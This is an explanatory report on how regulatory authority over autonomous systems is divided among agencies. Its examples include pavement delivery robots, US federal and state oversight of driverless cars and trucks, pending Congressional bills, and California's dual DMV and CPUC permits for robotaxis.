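# Split regulatory authority over autonomous systems and general AI agents

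## Remits, gaps, overlaps and conflicts

Split regulatory authority means dividing responsibility for one product, activity or system among several public bodies. It is common in every field of government. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, Freeman and Rossi (2012) count fifteen US federal agencies with a role in food safety.

Autonomous systems are machines or programs that act without a person directing each step. They tend to fall under several regulators at once, because one system can do what used to take a product and a trained person. A driverless taxi, for example, is a vehicle, but it also does a driver's work and carries paying passengers. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, with limited human oversight. A general AI agent is one that its developer did not build for any one sector or task. General agents widen this overlap,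 because the same agent may arrange a payment and answer a medical question.

### What a remit contains

A regulator's remit is the set of matters the law empowers it to act on, and the powers it has over them. A full description covers the subject matter, who is bound, what powers the regulator has and the territory where they apply.

Regulators that share a subject can differ in whom they regulate, what remedies they seek and where they have authority. Four federal agencies administer the US Federal Deposit Insurance Act, each for its own set of banks. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce American antitrust law, but Freeman and Rossi note that the department pursues criminal penalties and triple damages, while the commission tends to seek orders about future conduct. As salmon migrate, responsibility for them moves between the Interior Department, which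 covers fresh water, and the Commerce Department, which covers the sea.

Camacho and Glicksman (2014), in *Functional Government in 3-D*, distinguish an agency's subject matter from its function, meaning the kind of task it performs (monitoring, research, funding, planning, setting standards, issuing permits or enforcing). Under the US Clean Air Act, for instance, the Environmental Protection Agency and the states both deal with air pollution, but the agency sets national air quality standards and the states draw up the plans for meeting them.

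Powers also differ in when a regulator can use them. Pre-market approval is permission a firm must get before it sells or uses a system. DDOT's *District Department of Transportation Issues Two Additional Permits for Personal Delivery Devices* (2026), a notice from the transport department of Washington, DC, records such permits for two firms whose small wheeled robots deliver food along pavements. Action after harm includes fines, recalls and the withdrawal of permits.

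Where the law requires prior approval, a machine stays off the street until the regulator approves it, and the applicant has to supply the evidence. If the regulator can act only after harm, the machine runs until the regulator learns of a problem, so oversight depends heavily on whether anyone has a duty to report one. Many schemes combine the two approaches. Chicago issues permits to robot firms in advance, and CBS News reports that the permit terms require the firms to report injuries.

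### Where the lines run

Legislatures divide authority for many reasons, and sometimes by accident. The dividing lines themselves are easier to list.

One way to divide authority is to regulate the machine separately from its operator. TransportXtra's *Self driving technology framework consultation launched* describes Britain's planned rules for self-driving vehicles, in which type approval, which checks the vehicle's design, is separate from the licensing of firms that operate vehicles with nobody in charge on board. Carrying paying passengers is a service that would need its own permit.

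Authority can also follow the type of harm. A sector regulator covers one field, such as aviation or medicine, while a horizontal regulator, such as a data protection authority, covers one kind of harm or one technology across all fields. Authority is also divided by level of government, and a delivery robot on a suburban pavement can fall under several authorities in one trip. According to Arlington County's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) in Arlington*, Virginia's state code allows the robots on the county's pavements, while a federal statute governs any hazardous materials they carry. In Louisiana, federal airport regulations apply to the robots alongside state law, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Act 437 (HB 606)* (2026).

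Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state or local law. The federal law may set only a floor, which lets states regulate more strictly, or a ceiling, which bars them from doing so.

States can similarly override the rules of their own towns. The Iowa Legislature (2021) barred local authorities from adding licences for delivery robots or limiting when and where they operate, and the West Virginia Legislature also bars local limits on hours and zones. Arizona's statute, which FindLaw reproduces, contains a similar ban but lets a town keep the robots out of a specified zone.

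### Gaps in power, information and will

A gap is a hazard that no regulator has the power, information or will to deal with. The remedy depends on which of these is missing. Legislation can supply power and a reporting duty can supply information, but neither will do much if the regulator is unwilling to act.

Gaps in legal power have received the most precise treatment. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, calls them "underlap": a legislature addresses some field of policy and gives a part of it to no agency. In a later essay on American financial reform, Gersen, in *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street*, builds a small typology from two yes-or-no properties. Authority is exclusive if no two agencies hold the same piece of it, and complete if the agencies between them cover the whole field. The combinations give four schemes:

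| | Complete | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| **Exclusive** | No overlap, no gap in power | No overlap, a gap in power |
| **Not exclusive** | Overlap, no gap in power | Overlap and a gap in power |

People tend to forget the bottom right-hand cell, in which two agencies overlap in one part of a field while another part has no regulator. Gersen adds that it will usually be unclear how large such a gap is, or even whether it exists.

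It is unclear whether existing British law covers pavement delivery robots. The transport minister Lord Hendy (2026), in *Delivery Services*, a written answer to Parliament, said that no specific legislation for them existed. But in a letter, *Lord Hendy to Baroness Boycott on pavement robots*, he wrote that the robots probably count as mechanically propelled vehicles and may count as motor vehicles, in which case the law on motor vehicles applies to them on pavements too. No court has tested the point. *Delivery robots taking over UK pavements* (2026), by the pedestrian charity Living Streets, found the robots at work in Sheffield, Leeds, Reading, Cambridge and Bristol, in some cases without the local authority's consent. If Hendy's reading is right, the authorities already have rules to enforce and mostly lack the will to enforce them; if it is wrong, they may lack the power as well. Ministers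 have chosen to legislate, and Lightwood (2026), in *Delivery Services*, promised a new legal category of low-speed, zero-emission vehicles, on the ground that the present law does not give businesses enough certainty to invest.

Chicago's transport and consumer protection departments jointly run the city's permit scheme for delivery robots. After robots crashed into the glass of bus shelters in 2026, Government Technology reported that the two departments said they were in contact with the firms to understand what had led to the crashes. A city in that position can withdraw a permit, but it depends on the permit holder for much of the evidence it needs to decide whether to do so.

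A regulator that does not want to act may claim that it has no authority to do so. The US Environmental Protection Agency insisted for years that it had no jurisdiction over greenhouse gases, which Gersen treats as an example of an agency claiming less authority than the law gave it. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act authorised the agency to regulate them. Freeman and Rossi point out that the ruling also created a potential overlap, because limits on a car's emissions affect its fuel economy, which the highway safety regulator oversees.

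### Overlap, consent and coordination

An overlap is a hazard or activity that falls within the remit of two or more regulators. Camacho and Glicksman use a stricter test, which counts two agencies as overlapping only if both their subject matter and their function intersect. By that test, an agency that sets standards does not overlap with one that issues permits under those standards. The wider definition is better for finding every body that could act on a hazard, and the stricter one is better for finding duplicated work.

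Freeman and Rossi think the usual word for all this, "redundancy", is misleading, because so little of it is plain duplication. They prefer "shared regulatory space" and describe four kinds:

- Overlapping functions, where agencies have essentially the same job. Antitrust enforcement is their example.
- Related assignments, where agencies do the same kind of job in neighbouring fields. The Food and Drug Administration sets safety standards for most foods, and the Department of Agriculture does so for meat, poultry and processed eggs.
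- Interacting assignments, where agencies with different missions have to cooperate on some task. Federal land agencies manage most of the territory along the US border, so the border patrol needs their help, although their main duty is to the land.
- Concurrence requirements, where every agency must agree before an activity can go ahead. A power line across federal land may need the approval of many regulators and land managers.

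Concurrent approval, also called concurrence, is an arrangement in which several regulators must all consent before a system may operate, so any one of them can block it. Britain's permits for self-driving taxi and bus services work this way. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* lists the consent of the relevant local authorities and transport bodies among the permit requirements.

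Concurrent approval has nearly the opposite effect from overlap in which any one regulator may act alone, though the two are easy to confuse. Under concurrent approval, a single agency's refusal is enough to block a perfectly safe product. Gersen calls the other arrangement "either-or enforcement". Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, the securities regulator may enforce certain rules made by the futures regulator, and vice versa, so a firm that breaks one of these rules escapes only if both agencies hold back.

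Gersen doubts that adding a second enforcer must make enforcement more likely, because enforcement is costly and each agency may hope that the other will act. The volunteer's dilemma, a standard model from game theory, illustrates how large the effect could be. Suppose each agency values enforcement at *v*, whoever carries it out, and the agency that acts bears a cost *c*, smaller than *v*. A sole enforcer always acts, since *v* − *c* is positive. Now suppose two agencies decide separately, each acting with probability *p*. In the symmetric equilibrium, acting is worth *v* − *c*, waiting is worth *pv*, and the two are equal. So *p* = 1 − *c*/*v*, and the chance that neither agency acts is (*c*/*v*)². If enforcement costs half of what it is worth, a quarter of the violations that a single agency would have pursued go unpunished. The model also has equilibria in which one agency always acts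 and the other never does, so the two can avoid this loss by agreeing in advance who takes the lead.

William Buzbee, a law professor, finds a similar weakness wherever many bodies could take up the same problem, which he calls a regulatory commons. Voters are unlikely to blame any one body for the problem, and if one does act, the others' decisions may undo its work. Several bodies can therefore have authority over a problem without any of them being willing to address it.

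Dodd-Frank contains another device, which Gersen labels "Mother-May-I". It lets a council made up largely of the heads of financial agencies vote, by majority, to require one of those agencies to take enforcement action against a particular institution that clears and settles payments. This deals with an agency's unwillingness to act, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell who is responsible for the decision.

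Overlap between agencies is a separate matter from coordination. Camacho and Glicksman give the example of one agency that controls asbestos from factory chimneys and another that controls it in brake linings. Neither has authority over the other's source, but the two could agree on a common target level of risk. Merging agencies does not guarantee less overlap either. In 2012 President Obama proposed merging six business and trade agencies into one department, partly to end duplication. Camacho and Glicksman observe that the department's four planned divisions would still have had seemingly overlapping jurisdictions.

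### Conflict

A conflict exists when a firm cannot meet two regulators' requirements at once, or when one regulator's act defeats another's. Overlap makes conflict possible, but two regulators can also supervise the same firm for decades under compatible rules.

Sometimes a law lets one regulator overrule another. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the Financial Stability Oversight Council may set aside a final regulation of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A member agency must petition within ten days of the rule's publication, and two-thirds of the council's members must vote in favour, each having formally determined that the rule endangers the banking or financial system. Gersen regards this as only a modest limit on the bureau's independence. Conflicts that nobody planned for are harder to resolve, because there may be no procedure for deciding which regulator prevails.

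### A delivery robot on a pavement

A delivery robot in an invented town can illustrate these terms. The town has four authorities, whose rules are drawn from several real places. Living Streets' *Delivery Robots* describes such robots as box-shaped and wheeled, steering by cameras, sensors and GPS, usually at up to 4 mph in Britain. The robots in Jersey City weigh up to 55 pounds, according to the NJ Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center.

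The state's vehicle regulator approves the robot's design before sale and may withdraw approval if the design proves faulty. It sees the maker's test results but receives no reports from the street. The town's permit office licenses the delivery firm and can revoke the licence if a robot hurts someone. It receives reports of every collision, as well as residents' complaints, but state law bars it from regulating the robots' equipment, numbers, hours or routes. The police enforce the state's rules of conduct on pavements, including a rule that a person must monitor each robot. A data protection authority can fine any firm that misuses personal information, and firms must tell it what their cameras record.

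| Hazard | Vehicle regulator | Permit office | Police | Data protection authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot knocks down a pedestrian | Power | Power and information | Power and information | Neither |
| Robots crowd a street and block wheelchairs | Neither | Information | Information | Neither |
| A software update makes robots misjudge glass | Power | Information | Neither | Neither |
| Cameras store pictures of passers-by | Neither | Neither | Neither | Power and information |
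| One remote worker watches too many robots | Neither | Neither | Power | Neither |

The case of the knocked-down pedestrian is an overlap because three authorities can respond: the vehicle regulator, the permit office and the police. Under Camacho and Glicksman's stricter test, only the permit office and the police overlap, because both take enforcement action after an injury, whereas the vehicle regulator approves designs. Either of the two may act alone, so each may wait for the other, and a table of power and information cannot show whether they will. The same town also has concurrent approval, since the robot needs both the vehicle regulator's approval and the permit office's licence before it can start work.

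Crowding is a gap in power. The problem is obvious, but no single robot breaks a rule, and state law prevents the permit office, which would naturally deal with crowding, from acting. A clause like Arizona's, which lets towns close off a zone, would give the office the power it needs.

The faulty update is a more awkward case, because one authority has the power to act and another has the information, so no regulator can currently deal with the hazard. The permit office could fix this by forwarding its collision reports to the authority with the power to act. The overworked remote worker is a simpler information gap. The police could enforce the monitoring rule, but nobody tells them how many robots each worker watches, and the control room may be in another state. One authority has everything it needs to deal with the stored pictures, so there is no gap or overlap.

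Rules about those cameras could conflict. Suppose the permit office requires firms to keep a month of video so that it can investigate collisions, and the data protection authority orders them to delete pictures of passers-by on the day they are taken. A firm could not obey both. This example is hypothetical, but Hoboken, New Jersey, bars delivery robots from storing any personal information, and the firms in Chicago told CBS News that they review video footage whenever someone reports a safety issue.

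### Why autonomy makes the lines harder to draw

Autonomy adds to the usual difficulties of split authority because older law applies some rules to a product and others to its human operator. The maker of a van must follow rules on brakes, lights and weight, while the driver must follow rules on licences, sobriety and giving way. This division worked well while the van and the driver were separate, and it let a different regulator deal with each. An autonomous system is both product and operator. When a firm changes the software that decides when to brake, it modifies a product and, in a sense, retrains a driver, so either regulator could reasonably claim the change or disown it.

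Legislatures classify pavement delivery robots in very different ways, which affects which rules apply and often who enforces them. In England, the Highways Act 1835 bans "carriages" from pavements, and Eastern Eye's *England moves closer to legalising delivery robots* names the Act as the main legal obstacle to the robots. Missouri's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, provides that a delivery robot is not a vehicle. New Hampshire General Court's *Special Rules for Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers* gives the robot a pedestrian's rights and duties on the pavement but also requires it to yield to human pedestrians.

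A court cannot fine a robot for failing to yield, so legislatures name someone to be responsible in place of a driver. Missouri defines the "operator" as the entity, or its agent, that controls or monitors the robot's navigation and operation. The definition excludes the customer and anyone who only arranges and dispatches a delivery, so a food-ordering company could send out robots without being the operator of any of them.

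## Driverless vehicles: when the vehicle and the driver have different regulators

In the United States, federal regulators mostly deal with the car, and the states mostly deal with the person driving it. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within set conditions. It is therefore both part of the car and its driver, so it falls within both federal and state areas of responsibility.

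### The American division

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the federal Department of Transportation, writes the safety standards for new vehicles, including those for brakes, lights and seat belts. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet every applicable standard and can then sell them without NHTSA's prior approval. NHTSA can test vehicles after they go on sale, and it can order a recall if they violate a standard or have a safety defect. Its power over defects is broader, because a defect can be in something no standard covers, including software.

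Self-certification limits what a standard can require. A manufacturer must be able to determine for itself whether it has complied, so each standard needs a test with a clear result. A standard can set a maximum stopping distance, for example, but not a general duty to drive sensibly.

States license drivers, register vehicles and write most traffic law, which the police enforce. The state driving test is the only time an official checks in advance that whoever controls a car can drive it.

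Commercial trucks have another federal regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which is in the same department as NHTSA. States license truck drivers, but to federal standards. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) explains that federal rules also cover registration, inspection and working hours. For trucks, the federal government therefore regulates much about the driver as well as the vehicle.

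### What the system takes over

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026, defines the driving task to include steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The definition excludes decisions about when and where to travel.

The bill takes its terms from SAE International, an engineering standards body that ranks driving automation by level. At Level 2, the system steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road throughout. A Level 3 system performs the whole driving task but may ask a person in the driver's seat to take over. A Level 4 system doesn't need that person as long as it stays within set conditions, and a Level 5 system can drive in any conditions. Only Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems. Waymo's robotaxis operate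 at Level 4.

An operational design domain is the places and conditions in which the maker designed the system to operate. It can specify geography, weather, time of day, and features that a road must have or lack. Suppose a robotaxi's domain is the streets of one city in dry weather. If it starts to rain, the taxi is outside its domain even though it is still in the city. It must then reach what the bill calls a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash.

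A state can restrict a person's licence to daylight driving, but under federal law the maker of an automated driving system decides whether it drives at night.

### What no federal body approves

NHTSA's brake standard for light vehicles shows how little of the driver's work federal rules cover. It sets stopping distances and requires a brake control that a person works by hand or foot. In June 2026 the agency proposed dropping the control requirement, but not the stopping distances, for vehicles that no human will ever drive. The standard does not address whether a vehicle brakes appropriately in a given situation, which NHTSA describes in the proposal as "an independent question relating to Automated Driving System (ADS) performance" (quoted in a review by the law firm Covington, 2026). A vehicle could therefore meet the standard even if its software fails to brake for a pedestrian.

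No other federal standard answers that question. According to an entry in the Office of Management and Budget's federal rulemaking agenda, there is no uniform approach to assessing the safety of these vehicles on public roads. States that want a check before deployment have had to devise their own, as California did with its two permits.

Before deployment, federal regulators most closely scrutinize vehicles that lack manual controls, regardless of how well their software drives. A firm that fits an automated driving system to an ordinary car and keeps the steering wheel and pedals needs no federal permission to let the software drive, but one that removes the pedals may need an exemption. Zoox, whose robotaxis have no manual controls, applied in September 2025 for an exemption from parts of eight federal standards so that it could charge for rides. To grant it, NHTSA generally has to find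 that the exemption is in the public interest and that the vehicle would be at least as safe as a compliant one. Covington reports that the agency had received more than a hundred comments by April 2026 and had still not decided by the summer.

The gap in regulating driving competence is partly legal, because NHTSA has no power to approve vehicles before sale. NHTSA can set a standard for how automated vehicles drive, and the agenda entry cites its ordinary statutory authority for doing so, but the main obstacle is the lack of a driving test that gives clear, repeatable results.

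NHTSA is much better placed to act after a crash. A standing order requires companies to report incidents, and the agency can order recalls for defective software. In May 2026 it opened an evaluation of the robotaxi developer Avride after crashes in Texas. According to Covington, the agency was concerned with how the system changed lanes, responded to other vehicles and dealt with stationary objects partly blocking its lane. A driving examiner would assess much the same skills before issuing a licence.

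### A ticket with no driver to receive it

Traffic enforcement depends on someone being in the driver's seat. An officer cites the driver, who may pay a fine and, after enough offences, lose their licence. When a driverless car makes an illegal turn, the officer has all the information needed for a citation but may lack the legal power to issue one because there is no driver to cite.

California's legislature addressed it in Assembly Bill 1777, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved detailed rules on 28 April 2026. Zhou (2026), in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, reports that police can now cite the company for a violation by one of its vehicles. Other provisions deal with emergencies:

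- Companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds.
- Each vehicle needs a two-way voice link through which an officer can reach a remote human operator.
- Emergency officials can order a company to direct its fleet out of an area, or away from it, within two minutes.

Companies had until 1 July to comply. The San Francisco Fire Department had complained of dozens of incidents in 2023 in which driverless vehicles got in the way of its crews. In December 2025 a blackout knocked out the city's traffic signals, and stationary Waymo cars blocked intersections.

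A company doesn't hold a driver's licence, so the heavier penalty is losing its state permit. The department can restrict or suspend the permit of a firm whose vehicles break an order to avoid an area. A state that issues no permits would need another sanction, because a fine set for individual motorists would have little effect on a company as large as Alphabet.

Citations also work differently for a fleet. A ticket may persuade a person to drive more carefully, whereas a ticket to Waymo improves its cars' driving only if the company changes the software they all use. But one such change can correct thousands of vehicles at once.

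Jeff Farrah, who heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, said the California rules gave companies "a clear, workable path to test and deploy". Ahmed Banafa, an engineering professor at San Jose State University, also thought the rules were clearer, but expected them to add costs and slow some launches.

In July 2026, the Department of Transportation warned that a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public" and urged developers to find fixes, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. By then, California had a 30-second rule and could suspend permits. NHTSA had no comparable standard to enforce, but it could pursue a recall if it found a defect.

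### A truck with nobody to set out the triangles

When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder, FMCSA's rules require the driver to place warning devices, usually reflective triangles, around it. A truck with nobody on board cannot comply. This problem differs from the traffic ticket because the same regulator made the rule and can waive it.

FMCSA has used that power inconsistently. It refused an exemption that Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, requested in 2024. Aurora sued, then dropped the case in October 2025. In January 2026, under a new administration, FMCSA granted a temporary waiver that other operators could also request. According to Covington, the waiver was due to expire on 9 April, and the agency extended it to 9 July. Aurora separately requested a five-year exemption for itself and other operators of Level 4 trucks, and FMCSA invited comments on that request in April.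 Companies can run trucks under three-month waivers, but have little basis for planning a freight network.

The obvious replacement for the triangles is a flashing light on the cab. That would turn a driver's duty into a piece of equipment, and an NHTSA standard covers vehicle lighting. NHTSA is already revising that standard for automated vehicles. *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) describes an October 2026 proposal that includes cyan lights for vehicles with automated driving systems. So two agencies in one department can each regulate how a stopped truck warns the traffic behind it.

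States are also writing their own rules for these trucks. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that the move from testing to deployment has met public wariness, pushback and litigation.

### Stopped school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while children get on or off. Waymo's vehicles repeatedly failed to slow or stop for such buses (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). At least three public bodies became involved, and each had a different part of what a full response required.

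The school district in Austin, Texas, had the most direct information. Cameras on its buses recorded Waymo cars passing them illegally about twenty times in the first half of the 2025–26 school year. The district asked Waymo to stop operating at times when children were getting on and off buses. Waymo declined, and the district had no power to force it to stop or to change its software.

NHTSA did have power over the software. It opened a defect investigation in October 2025, and in December Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles to install an update. The district's cameras kept recording violations after the update, which suggests that a completed recall is weak evidence that a driving fault is fixed.

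The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates crashes and other safety failures, began its own inquiry in January 2026. It can gather evidence and publish recommendations, but it cannot order anyone to follow them. In March 2026, the board reported on two fatal crashes involving Level 2 systems and blamed the crashes on drivers who relied too heavily on the automation. It recommended that NHTSA regulate such systems. Covington found that NHTSA had not responded by the summer.

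The school bus cases involved bodies with overlapping authority, but none of them had asked beforehand whether the system could recognise a stopped bus. Human drivers learn the rule on stopped school buses for the licence test. The public check of Waymo's cars in Austin took place on the road, through the school district's cameras.

### NHTSA's plan to test driving

NHTSA now proposes to fill the gap in competence itself. The agenda entry describes a future rule that would identify "behavioral competencies", the driving skills an automated vehicle must have, and set objective, practicable and repeatable tests for them. The tests would also cover the areas in which the system would be the sole driver. Jonathan Morrison, who runs the agency, said in the interview that Claims Journal carried that the aim is for a manufacturer to be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies.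 Every federal standard has to make this possible, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Driving is much harder to test under that condition than braking distance. A test with a dummy child crossing a track is repeatable, but a developer can tune its software to a known test, and a real child may run out from behind a parked van in the rain. Testing on a wide sample of real roads would be more realistic but less repeatable. NHTSA will have to balance realism against repeatability, probably by combining track tests, simulation and records from the road.

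The Department of Transportation made the project part of a national strategy in September 2026. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, promises the "first safety standards for automated vehicle competency". *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the department also plans regulations for driverless trucks and freight corridors across state lines as part of the strategy.

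In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules approved a global regulation for automated driving systems, with American support. The regulation could supply part of the content of a federal rule, but Covington points out that it will have no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA adopts it through its own rulemaking.

NHTSA has moved faster to remove old requirements than to write new ones. In the first half of 2026 it made four proposals to adapt standards for vehicles without human controls, covering gear displays, windscreen clearing and wiping, tyre labels and brakes. These changes are reasonable, since a vehicle with no driver does not need a gear display, but none would set a test for the software that replaces the driver. In June the agency also withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme proposed under the Biden administration. Industry comments had suggested that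 few companies would join, and safety groups thought a voluntary scheme was too weak.

### The SELF DRIVE Act

Congress could change how authority is divided between the regulators. The SELF DRIVE Act would require a manufacturer to develop a safety case before selling an automated driving system. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system "will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury". It would have to describe the hardware and software, the operational design domain, the hazard analysis and the criteria the manufacturer used to judge performance.

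Under the SELF DRIVE Act, the federal safety document would also have to explain how the vehicle meets a list of competencies. These include recognising the limits of its domain, responding to pedestrians, cyclists, emergency vehicles and school buses, and complying with state and local traffic law. The states would still write the traffic rules, but the federal document would have to address how the vehicle obeys them wherever it operates.

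The maker would write and certify the safety case and hand it to NHTSA on request, but would not need NHTSA to approve it before selling the vehicle. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to issue a standard requiring safety cases.

In return, the bill would preempt some state law. A state could not prohibit a manufacturer from selling a system or introducing it into interstate commerce if the manufacturer had developed a safety case. States would keep their authority over traffic laws, registration, vehicle inspections, congestion, insurance, general consumer protection and the environment, and people could still sue under common law.

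California would probably keep its power to cite companies, because that power is part of traffic law. It is less clear whether a state could still require a permit to operate. A court might treat refusing a permit as a rule about vehicles in use, which the state may keep, or as a partial ban on introducing them into commerce, which it may not impose. Adam Raviv, a lawyer at Sidley who analyzed an earlier draft, thought states might still be able to regulate vehicles already in use (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

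The bill would also shift crash reporting from the states to NHTSA. Manufacturers would report serious crashes to a national repository, generally within 30 days. States could no longer demand their own reports of those crashes, but state agencies would have access to the federal data. The repository would receive no report when a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. The ban on state reporting covers only crashes, though, so a state could require companies to report school bus violations.

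In February 2026 a panel of the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 12 to 11 to advance the bill. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, withdrew her co-sponsorship and voted against this version, but predicted that the two parties would eventually agree on a framework.

### Trucks in a separate bill

The truck provisions are in the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion transport funding bill that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure approved by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026. The House divides oversight the same way the agencies divide regulation. Transportation and Infrastructure oversees truck operations and FMCSA, while Energy and Commerce oversees vehicle safety and NHTSA.

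Peters and colleagues describe a safety case for trucks that resembles the one in the SELF DRIVE Act but uses a different threshold. Manufacturers would have to show that a driverless truck performs at least as safely as a human-driven one. The SELF DRIVE Act would require the absence of unreasonable risk, with no direct comparison to human drivers. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, one truck might need to satisfy both tests.

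The truck bill also keeps more of the rules that apply to human drivers. A human operator would have to be on board when a truck or bus carries placarded hazardous materials or mainly children. Remote drivers would need the proper commercial licences, their monitoring time would count towards the legal limit on driving hours, and they would have to work in the United States. These rules would not cover Waymo's robotaxis. The company's chief safety officer told a Senate committee in February 2026 that some of its remote operators work abroad, including in the Philippines.

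The bill would permit, but not require, cab-mounted warning beacons for stopped trucks. It would also confirm that existing federal preemption of state truck safety rules extends to automated trucks.

If only the truck bill became law, driverless trucks would need a safety case but driverless taxis on the same roads would not. The Senate may avoid this result, because its Commerce Committee is reportedly working on legislation for both.

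### Objections and the industry's reply

Objections to the SELF DRIVE Act mainly concern preemption and information. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, complained to the House committee that manufacturers would not have to submit their safety cases routinely. The bill's text supports his claim. NHTSA could request any safety case, but it would first need a reason to ask and staff to read it. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted more data on unexpected stops and how they affect emergency crews, because most of these stops would never appear in a crash database.

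The states risk giving up a check before the federal government has replaced it. Preemption would require only that the manufacturer had developed a safety case, so it could begin before NHTSA had issued its standard.

Carmakers reply that separate state rules delay vehicles that would save lives. Hillary Cain of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, their trade association, told the committee that automated vehicles will reduce crashes and help elderly and disabled people to travel, and that national standards are the best way to deploy them safely. In its agenda entry, NHTSA similarly complains of a "patchwork" of state laws. This is a good argument for a single national driving test for automated vehicles, but a less persuasive one for restricting the states now, because that test does not yet exist.

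Critics also object to the truck provisions. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports objections that BUILD America 250 would weaken truck safety standards and allow a rapid rollout of untested automated vehicles. Another group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, has criticized NHTSA's November 2026 proposal to give carmakers until 2031, two years longer than planned, to fit better automatic emergency braking to new cars. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the group calling this "particularly confounding" when the department is speeding up the deployment of automated vehicles that rely on automatic braking. Morrison attributed the delay to slower progress in the technology than expected.

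### The position in December 2026

No federal standard for driving competence is in force, and neither bill has become law.

| Measure | Latest step | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral competencies | First request for comment planned for October 2026 | A proposed rule, then a final one |
| Brake controls | Comment period ended on 27 July 2026 | A final rule |
| Lights for automated vehicles | Proposal announced on 23 October 2026 | A final rule |
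| SELF DRIVE Act | Panel vote in February 2026; no bipartisan agreement by June | Votes in the House and Senate |
| BUILD America 250 Act | Committee vote in May 2026 | Votes in the House and Senate |

Morrison hopes to complete the competency rule before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, so robotaxis will probably carry passengers for at least another two years before any federal test of their driving applies.

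The truck bill depends on the wider dispute over transport funding. In July Sam Graves, who chairs the transport committee, postponed a House vote until after the August recess, as Ogozalek reported in *Graves* (2026). Congress then extended the existing programmes to 11 December, according to the public transport industry association APTA's bulletin *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026). Democrats won the House in the November elections, and campaigners urged them to abandon the bill. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the committee next, replied that he would not start from scratch. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Larsen would have to reintroduce the truck provisions.

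## Several permits for one service: California's robotaxis

A company that wants to sell driverless rides in California needs approval from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether that car may carry paying passengers. The CPUC mainly regulates utilities such as electricity companies, but it also licenses limousines and other hired cars. Either agency can block the service, so the arrangement is an example of concurrent approval.

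The CPUC requires a company to hold a DMV permit before it can charge for driverless rides, so a company that loses its DMV permit also loses its taxi business. A company with only the DMV permit can send out empty cars but cannot charge for rides.

### What each agency examines

The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a letter approving Waymo's latest expansion, describes the division of work. A manufacturer applies to the DMV and specifies the operational design domain of its cars. The DMV grants the permit if the application is complete and the DMV is satisfied that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The manufacturer must get the DMV to approve an amended application before its cars drive in new areas.

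In April 2026 the DMV began requiring more evidence from manufacturers, under the same package of rules that lets police cite companies for traffic violations. A manufacturer must now test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to deploy, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each testing phase must cover 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, and the manufacturer must prepare a safety case. According to a 2026 California State Assembly paper, thirty-six companies have a permit to test with a driver and six have a permit to test without one.

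The CPUC's older authority covers "charter-party carriers", businesses that carry people by motor vehicle for pay, whether or not the vehicles are automated. A robotaxi company needs an ordinary charter-party permit and then admission to one of four autonomous vehicle programmes. The programmes differ in whether a safety driver is on board and whether the company may charge fares.

For paid rides with no driver, the company must insure its cars and write a Passenger Safety Plan. Much of the plan covers things a human taxi driver would handle. It must explain how passengers find the right car and get out safely, how they can contact someone during the ride, and what the company will do if a hostile person threatens them. These protections must also work for passengers who are blind or have limited mobility.

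The CPUC does not reassess the driving. When it created the paid programmes in 2020, it deferred to the DMV on safety and to the state's air regulator on emissions, as Streetsblog SF's *Pros and Cons of the California Public Utility Commission Decision* (2020) reported. Some events still concern both agencies. A robotaxi that stops dead at an intersection concerns the DMV because it has failed at driving, and also concerns the CPUC if it has stranded a passenger.

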